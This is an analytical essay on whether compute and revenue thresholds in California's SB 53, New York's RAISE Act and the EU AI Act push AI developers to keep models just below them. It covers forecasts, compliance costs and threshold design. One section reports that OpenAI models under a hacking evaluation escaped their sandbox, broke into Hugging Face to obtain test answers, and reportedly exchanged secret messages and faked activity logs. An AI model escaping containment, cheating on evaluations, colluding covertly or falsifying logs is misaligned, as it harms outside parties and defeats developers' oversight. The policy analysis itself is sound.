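Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would be above each threshold by the end of 2028. They expected total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.

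Epoch AI instead started from the largest training run. It projected that run's size from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run, then estimated how many other models would come close to that size. Its ranges in the table extend from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median number of models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
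| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

If Epoch AI's median grows at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 118 models at the end of 2028. That is almost 50% above Kumar and Manning's median, though still within their range. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same dataset, so their broad agreement is weaker support for either one than it would be if they used separate data.

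The number of models a law would cover may differ from both forecasts. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and that it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. But the rules might also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which their forecast leaves out.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, which is what David Sacks wants. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number above a fixed threshold would grow faster each year.

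These forecasts are poor counterfactuals for measuring avoidance. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that regulation could discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, which would make their forecast too high. Slower investment or more efficient training would have the same effect. The forecast ranges are also very wide. If 81 models would have passed 10^26 without any law, and a third of them stayed below it because of the law, the remaining 54 would still be within the range.

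### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on 4 December 2026 that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it uses to train Claude. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that disclosing this had a competitive downside, but that the issue had become too important to keep it secret.

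The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run, according to a follow-up by McCandlish that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This matters because California counts this later training too. backslashN also quotes Anthropic as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less".

In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably had as well. Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold, and possibly Opus 5.0 too.

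Nesov's revised estimate shows how far off a well-informed outsider can be. Nesov had assumed that the Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's threshold. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The new figures are also guesses, chosen to fit what Anthropic had said.

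### Is this bunching?

A developer that wants to avoid a notch has no reason to stop far below it, since every operation it gives up makes the model a little worse. If Anthropic had limited its training runs because of SB 53, many of them would probably be just below 10^26. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, but the phrase "considerably less" suggests that many were not close to that threshold.

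McCandlish's figure already includes later training to improve the model, so a developer's wish to leave room for that training would not explain a low total. Caution could explain a total of 8 × 10^25, but is unlikely to explain one of 2 × 10^25.

McCandlish's explanation is that many recent capability gains came from better algorithms rather than more compute. Nesov guesses that methods first available in 2026 give about three times as much effective compute, so a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now need about 10^26. Improvements like this could bring many models below the threshold without any developer trying to avoid it.

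However, efficiency alone does not explain why a company would use less compute, because it could spend the same amount and get a better model. In the worked model of a notch, a firm that gets more value from each operation would want to buy more of them. Anthropic may have had other reasons to keep its models small, since larger models cost more to run and the company also needs chips for research and for serving customers. Its training runs also may not have shrunk at all. McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated the runs, not that the runs had become smaller.

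If Anthropic's largest models are above the 10^26 threshold, as Nesov suspects, the company would also have gained little from keeping another model below it. It would already have been a large frontier developer under SB 53, so it would have avoided only that model's transparency report.

Anthropic's policy proposals are also evidence against avoidance. The company described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their figures. If lawmakers adopted the lower threshold, a company that had been keeping its models below 10^26 would lose the benefit of doing so.

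This argument has limits, because asking for a stricter law costs much less than complying with one, and a large company can absorb fixed costs that would burden a smaller rival. Anthropic is not alone in asking for tougher rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Such requests suggest that these companies can tolerate the rules, but are weak evidence of how they plan their training runs.

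On balance, the disclosure is not evidence of bunching, but it does not rule bunching out. That would require the total training compute of every model, including those released before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and McCandlish described only models released after that date. The disclosure is much better evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some highly capable models. McCandlish concludes that regulators should consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, not only the size of a single training run.

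On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures for another measure, *pretraining loss*, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

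A limit on pretraining loss would account for better algorithms, which a limit on compute ignores. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer at the limit could therefore keep its loss unchanged and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

### Coverage of the Hugging Face incident

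According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that the law's reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold had left a hacking incident outside its rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

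California officials have been less specific. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow may have meant the compute threshold or the level of harm that makes an incident reportable. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests the office was referring to the kind of incident rather than the size of the model.

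The law's wording gives that explanation strong support. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the hack caused none of the harm they describe. The remaining category requires all of the following:

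- A frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the hack arguably met the first two conditions. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to complete its test, although they may just have been trying every available way to solve the task. The test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled setting, and OpenAI does not seem to have designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the hack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than the mass harm the law is meant to address.

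KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more persuasive, since the exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". They wrote soon after the incident, when little was public about whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local later reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but does little to show that the condition about catastrophic risk was met.

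McCandlish's explanation could also be right. The category about deception applies only to a "frontier model", so it would not cover the incident if both of OpenAI's models had been trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. Arnold and Llerena describe both as frontier models but do not discuss their compute. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local takes this to mean the law's threat levels, but she could also have meant compute.

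California's governor introduced the state's November recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The announcement calls for wider incident reporting but gives no new compute figure. This fits the view that the definition of an incident was too narrow, but does not show why the Hugging Face hack went unreported.

The narrow definition is therefore the better-supported explanation, because lawyers have compared the known facts with its wording, while the compute explanation depends on training totals that laboratories usually keep secret. California may need to change both the definition and the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the incident reportable if the definition excluded it, and a broader definition would not have helped if the models were too small, unless it also covered smaller models.

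The EU has a lower compute threshold, and OpenAI did notify the authorities there, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the EU's rules, but that future ones may not be. The EU also has its own definition of a reportable incident, so the contrast with California does not show that the compute threshold made the difference.

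### Developers near $500 million in revenue

The best-known developers are far above the $500 million revenue threshold. SB 53 counts revenue from every line of business, which puts Google and Meta well over it, and OpenAI and Anthropic each earn billions of dollars a year. Bunching just below the threshold would have to come from smaller companies that train very large models. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to attempt training runs at the largest scales, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers to the frontier. Such companies could pass 10^26 operations before they have much revenue, unless they belong to a larger group.

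Outsiders often cannot tell which of these companies are close to the threshold, since private American companies generally do not have to publish their accounts. A fast-growing company would also not stay close to it for long. In 2025 Epoch AI noted that AI revenue was growing about as fast as investment in the largest training runs, which was tripling every year. At that rate, a developer's annualized revenue would rise from $450 million to $550 million in about two months. SB 53 uses calendar-year totals, so a developer could go from $200 million one year to $600 million the next without recording a total near $500 million.

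In their accounts of SB 53's first year, Mission Local and KQED do not mention any developer that made a model smaller, delayed a training run or held back sales to stay below a threshold. This is weak evidence that none did, because both outlets were writing about the Hugging Face incident rather than how companies plan, and a developer that had changed its plans would have little reason to announce it.

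Developers may also have had little reason to change anything yet. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A developer that doubts anyone will check its compute could misreport it instead of training a smaller model, as many French employers misreported their headcounts.

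The thresholds may soon change. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether anyone else can verify it.

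Training compute does well on the first of these tests because a developer can plan the size of a run. It does badly on the second, since the Opus estimates show how wrong outsiders can be about the size of a finished run. The department stopped accepting public comments on the definitions on 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure, but it must also assess recent evidence. It must also by law follow any definition that Congress adopts, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes, so a federal threshold could eventually replace California's.

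## What the evidence predicts for compute and revenue triggers

In the worked model, a firm stops at a threshold if its preferred size is less than r = (1 + √(F/S))² times the threshold, where F is the cost of crossing and S is what the firm spends at the threshold. For an AI developer, S is roughly the cost of a training run at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, which outsiders can estimate from chip prices. F is harder to estimate because it includes both the cost of paperwork and what the developer expects scrutiny to cost.

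### What a run and compliance cost

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Clark estimated that a training run costs about $10.4 million at 10^25 operations and $104 million at 10^26. Clark assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each and gets 40% of their top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million, to which Clark added 50% for bugs and other failures.

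IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. At those prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between $78 million and $364 million by Clark's method. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, reports a median of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100, so $100 million is still a reasonable round figure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a whole training programme at the 2026 frontier. But research staff account for a quarter to half of development costs, and a developer would pay most of those staff whether or not it stopped at the threshold.

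Published estimates of compliance costs are mostly below $2 million. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation would cost about €1.0 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The analysis included five extra staff working on evaluations for four to five months, outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

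A critic of regulation arrived at costs similar to those estimated by The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used leading language models to estimate how much work the RAISE Act, then a bill, would create for a frontier company. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first four years would cost about $1.5 million at the top of both ranges.

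The lowest estimate comes from the US Commerce Department, which expected in a Federal Register (2024) notice that a proposed reporting rule for runs above 10^26 operations would take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* calculates that this is 333 hours per company if there were 15, and reports that three trade groups thought the total was far too low. It also cites an executive at a payments company who expected costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

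These figures cover compliance work, but Spanish firms and American merging companies stayed below the thresholds mainly to avoid scrutiny. A developer might also fear delay. If it expects a new model to earn $500 million in profit in a year, each week of delay costs almost $10 million. The table therefore includes values of F well above the published estimates. It uses round figures of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion for S.

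| Cost of crossing (F) | r at 10^25 | r at 10^26 | r at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| $1 million | 1.73 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| $5 million | 2.91 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| $20 million | 5.83 | 2.09 | 1.30 |

With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a $5 million compliance cost would keep developers below the threshold if they otherwise wanted runs up to 1.5 times that size. A $20 million cost would do the same for runs up to about 2.1 times the threshold. The published estimates imply a limit of about 1.25 times the threshold or less. The response should be much larger at 10^25, because the same compliance cost is ten times as large relative to the cost of the run.

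A developer that has to buy its chips would respond less. The Future Society estimates that the hardware for a run costs about €192 million at 10^25 operations and €1.9 billion at 10^26. With those figures as S and the same organization's compliance cost estimates as F, r is only 1.15 and 1.05, respectively. Developers reuse their chips, so the right value of S is probably between the rental and purchase figures.

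The formula assumes that a model's value rises with the square root of compute, but nobody has measured this relationship well for AI products. If value rose with compute to the power 0.25, the $5 million cost would keep developers below the threshold if they would otherwise have used up to 1.39 times that much compute. For the $20 million cost, the limit would be 1.84 times the threshold. With a power of 0.75, the two limits would be 1.75 and 2.75 times the threshold.

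The formula also treats F as a cost that a developer avoids for good by stopping below the threshold. If its next run will cross the threshold anyway, the developer is probably only postponing that cost. Suppose the whole $5 million is a one-off cost of setting up a compliance programme. Postponing it by a year at a 10% interest rate saves about $450,000, which reduces r from 1.50 to 1.14. The same delay saves a full year of recurring costs, so fast growth should weaken the response to one-off costs much more than the response to recurring ones.

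### Whether anyone could detect the response

Public estimates of training compute are often off by more than a factor of 1.5 (0.18 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models fell more than fourfold (over 0.6 on the same scale). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, so two people could reach different totals even from the same records.

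A hand-worked example shows how these errors hide bunching. Suppose that without a law there would be ten models in each of the ranges below and in each similar range on either side. Then a law takes effect that costs $5 million to comply with, and all ten developers that wanted to use between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold amount of compute stop just below it. Outsiders estimate each model's compute with a random error, and about two-thirds of their estimates are within a factor of two of the true amount.

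| Training compute (in units of 10^26 operations) | Models without the law | Models with the law | Expected count from public estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.44 | 10 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 0.44–0.67 | 10 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.67–1.00 | 10 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 1.00–1.50 | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 1.50–2.25 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 2.25–3.38 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |

The law has doubled the number of models just below the threshold and emptied the range above it, but the distribution of public estimates is almost flat. A count of ten would often vary by about three by chance alone, while the law changes none of the expected counts by more than 0.4. Even the response to a $20 million cost would change them by only a little over one.

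An economist would have more trouble estimating a counterfactual from real data than from this example. Epoch AI finds that many models use little compute and a few use a great deal. The shape of this distribution has varied enough between years to change Epoch's projections by up to a factor of two. There are also fewer models near the top. In the median year since 2010, only three notable models used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run.

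Exact totals would help much more than a larger sample. Suppose an economist expected three models just below the threshold and three just above, but found six below and none above. If the counts varied independently by chance, a result at least that extreme would occur less than 1% of the time. Regulators could collect such totals, but they would have to check them. The EU's Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify the runs that developers declare and to find those they do not.

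Fast growth also leaves little time for bunching. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer whose training compute grew at that rate would go from the threshold to 1.5 times that level in 3.0 months, and to 2.1 times in 5.5 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is four- to sixfold growth, which would change the 3.0 months to between 2.7 and 3.5 months.

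Growth in training compute may slow soon. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, and longer runs probably make little economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a developer would spend 3.8 months between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold.

Since developers train large models one at a time, many would skip this range. A developer that trains one flagship model a year, each with five times the compute of the last, has only about a one-in-four chance of ever wanting one between 1 and 1.5 times a given threshold. About three in twelve such developers would face the decision, once each. In France, by contrast, over a thousand firms declared exactly 49 employees in one year.

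### Competition, existing practice and other routes to capability

Competition can eliminate bunching even when compliance is fairly expensive. A French firm that stays at 49 employees gives up some profit, but a developer that trains a weaker AI model to stay below a compute threshold may also lose customers to a rival. Suppose a developer wants a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. In the worked model, stopping at 10^26 loses it about $2 million, so it would stop there to avoid a $5 million compliance cost. If the weaker AI model also lost it $4 million of business, stopping would cost about $6 million in total, and the developer would cross the threshold.

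For the largest companies, compliance is cheap compared with compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, $20 million covers four to five hours of computing and infrastructure.

The relevant F also includes only the cost of duties a developer would not otherwise carry out. The Future Society notes that several of the EU's proposed requirements matched what AI companies already did. Rinehart quotes Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as writing that the bill "will not require many changes" for the vast majority of AI companies. This is more likely to be true of companies with established safety teams than of a newcomer hiring its first compliance officer.

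A developer that already complies with one frontier AI law may spend little more to comply with a second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these laws have similar requirements but differ in which models they cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also shows that California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York allows 72 hours. A developer that already complies in Europe would still have some extra work on crossing 10^26, but much less than one starting from nothing.

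Bunching could also be greater for AI than in the earlier cases, because developers can make a model more capable without using more training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite evidence that improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that capability increasingly depends on how much computation a model uses when it runs, which current thresholds do not count. If a developer can recover most of the lost capability in these ways, it gives up less by staying below a threshold.

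Heim and Koessler nonetheless consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent, since a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. That is true if the developer's methods stay the same, but methods improve quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer that cut its planned compute by a third would recover the lost capability in about five months. It could still lag behind its rivals, which would have the same algorithms.

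### Which developers would respond

Leading developers are unlikely to bunch their largest models below the threshold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. In the worked model, a developer that wanted a run of that size would lose about $153 million by stopping at 10^26. If it wanted 10^27, the scale that Sacks attributes to today's leading models, it would lose about $470 million. All published estimates of compliance costs are far lower than either figure.

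Leading developers also train smaller models. Once SB 53 covers a developer, keeping another model below 10^26 operations avoids little more than that model's transparency report. If the report costs $100,000, the developer would cut a training run's compute by at most about 6% to avoid it. Exact compute totals would refute this prediction if many of a leading developer's models fell between 80% and 100% of the threshold and few fell just above it, and if this pattern began only when the law was approaching or in force.

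Bunching is more plausible among companies that trail the leaders in AI but have high revenue from other products, because they would take on all of California's duties at once with their first frontier model. A retailer or carmaker, for example, would have no existing safety team to share the compliance work. If compliance cost $1 million to $5 million, such a company might shrink a training run planned at up to 1.2 to 1.5 times the threshold to stay below it.

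A start-up with little revenue would have to publish only a short report, so the model predicts little bunching just below 10^26 among start-ups and clearly more among high-revenue companies. If start-ups bunched as much as high-revenue companies, California's and New York's heavier duties would be a poor explanation. The start-ups might instead be worried about future laws or about being labelled frontier developers.

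The largest response should be at Europe's threshold of 10^25, which has no revenue condition. A $1 million cost would affect developers that wanted to train with up to 1.7 times the threshold. Clark expected the EU to regulate many more companies than its legislators had anticipated, because many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run.

Two features of the EU's rule should reduce bunching. A developer can leave the European market instead of shrinking its model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but remains subject to the duties if the Commission disagrees. The prediction of bunching would be wrong if exact compute totals showed as many models between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold as between 0.67 and 1 times, after allowing for the normal slope of the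 distribution.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, are the best group to study. Many publish a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so outsiders can estimate its training compute fairly accurately. They may also have a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on those duties as well as the new ones for systemic-risk models.

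How a developer responds to a threshold depends largely on whether it expects enforcement. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model in October 2026 and was six to seven months behind the best closed models. A Chinese developer without an American office may doubt that California or New York could fine it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), American companies that merely host its models do not become frontier developers under New York's law.

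American and European open-weight developers should therefore bunch more than Chinese ones, if any of them do. Equal bunching in both groups would suggest a cause other than the law, such as a shared preference for round numbers or a common limit on the size of chip clusters.

Few developers are likely to bunch just below $500 million in revenue. Suppose a developer keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It would turn away at most $20 million of sales to avoid a $5 million cost, so only developers that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $520 million would respond. A developer whose revenue triples every year has about a 4% chance of ever having annual revenue in that range, compared with about 22% for one growing by 20% a year.

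The easiest way to stay below $500 million is probably to delay signing or invoicing a large contract from December to January. The Spanish evidence suggests that firms near a revenue threshold change what they report at least as readily as what they sell. A cluster of frontier developers with annual revenue between $480 million and $500 million would refute the prediction of little bunching. Because so few companies are near this size, even two or three in that range would be surprising, especially if their growth resumed the following year.

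### Comparing threshold designs

If the duties cost the same, a lower compute threshold should cause more bunching, because the duties are a larger share of the cost of a smaller run. Duties costing $5 million could lead a developer to cut its planned compute by up to 66% at 10^25, compared with 33% at 10^26 and 13% at 10^27. A higher threshold therefore distorts fewer runs, but it also covers fewer models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26. Adding a high revenue condition at 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, should remove most of the bunching there. The prediction that lower thresholds cause larger cuts would be wrong if duties of similar cost led to proportionally larger cuts at the higher threshold.

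Legislators could also make duties increase gradually with compute spending. If a testing requirement cost 1% of the compute spending above 10^26, the threshold would be a kink rather than a notch. In the worked model, only developers that wanted up to 2% more compute than the threshold would stop there, and larger runs would shrink by about 2%. Evidence from Pakistan supports this. When the country replaced the notches in wage earners' income tax with kinks, the bunching around those notches disappeared.

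Many AI duties cannot grow this smoothly, because a company either has a safety framework or does not. Legislators could still spread the duties over several thresholds. Splitting a $5 million cost into five steps of $1 million, at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times 10^26, would reduce the largest cut from 33% to 17%. More developers would be close enough to a step to respond, but the distortions would be smaller. If developers bunched as strongly at a $1 million step as at a $5 million one, they would be responding to something other than the cost of the duties.

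Waiting several years before a duty begins works badly for AI. France's five-year rule gives a firm with a fluctuating headcount time to shrink again, but a developer's training compute would rise 3,125-fold in five years if it grew fivefold annually. Averaging revenue over three years would make it harder to avoid a threshold by moving a contract into January, but it would delay coverage. A developer with revenue of $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in successive years would average $433 million, so it would escape the heavier duties for another year.

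It makes more sense to keep a duty in force for some time after a developer drops below the threshold. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a company that reported a large run would have had to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. Such a rule removes most of the benefit of alternating between large and small runs. If developers alternated anyway, that would be evidence that the continuing duties were too light to matter.

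Joint conditions should reduce bunching at each threshold, because some firms already fall below the other threshold and the rest can choose whichever is cheaper to avoid. Nvidia made such a choice when it reduced its chips' link speed but kept their processing power. Developers that have never trained a frontier model provide a comparison at $500 million in revenue, since SB 53 gives them no reason to stay below it. If developers above 10^26 operations passed $500 million as smoothly as developers without frontier models, the joint condition would not be holding back their revenue.

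Counting affiliates together should prevent most of the splitting that Onji found in Japan. But a company could still sell its AI laboratory to independent owners and license the models back. Several such sales by companies just above $500 million in revenue would show that the definition of an affiliate was too narrow.

Heim and Koessler give good reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, which favours lowering it, while cheaper chips bring in companies with fewer resources, which favours raising it. *Trends in AI* reports that the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $30 million instead of $100 million. A $5 million compliance cost would then keep developers below the threshold if they wanted runs up to twice that size, compared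 with 1.5 times today. A fixed threshold would therefore deter newcomers more strongly each year, unless compliance also became cheaper.

Raising the threshold on a published schedule would encourage developers to wait. If the threshold rose fivefold a year, a developer planning a training run at 1.5 times the current threshold could avoid the duties by waiting three months, without making its model smaller. The effect would then appear in the dates of training runs instead of their sizes, with more runs starting just after each increase. An even flow of runs would count against this prediction.

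Regulators could instead keep the power to change the threshold or replace it with another measure, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's regulators can make rules under the RAISE Act, while California relies on its legislature to change definitions. The chip controls suggest that firms respond to a threshold even when officials may soon move it, but Nvidia could sell a redesigned chip for months before the next revision. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid a duty may lose the benefit before recovering the cost, so frequent changes to the threshold should reduce bunching. This prediction would be wrong if developers kept training models just below 10^26 while legislators were openly preparing to lower the threshold to 10^25.
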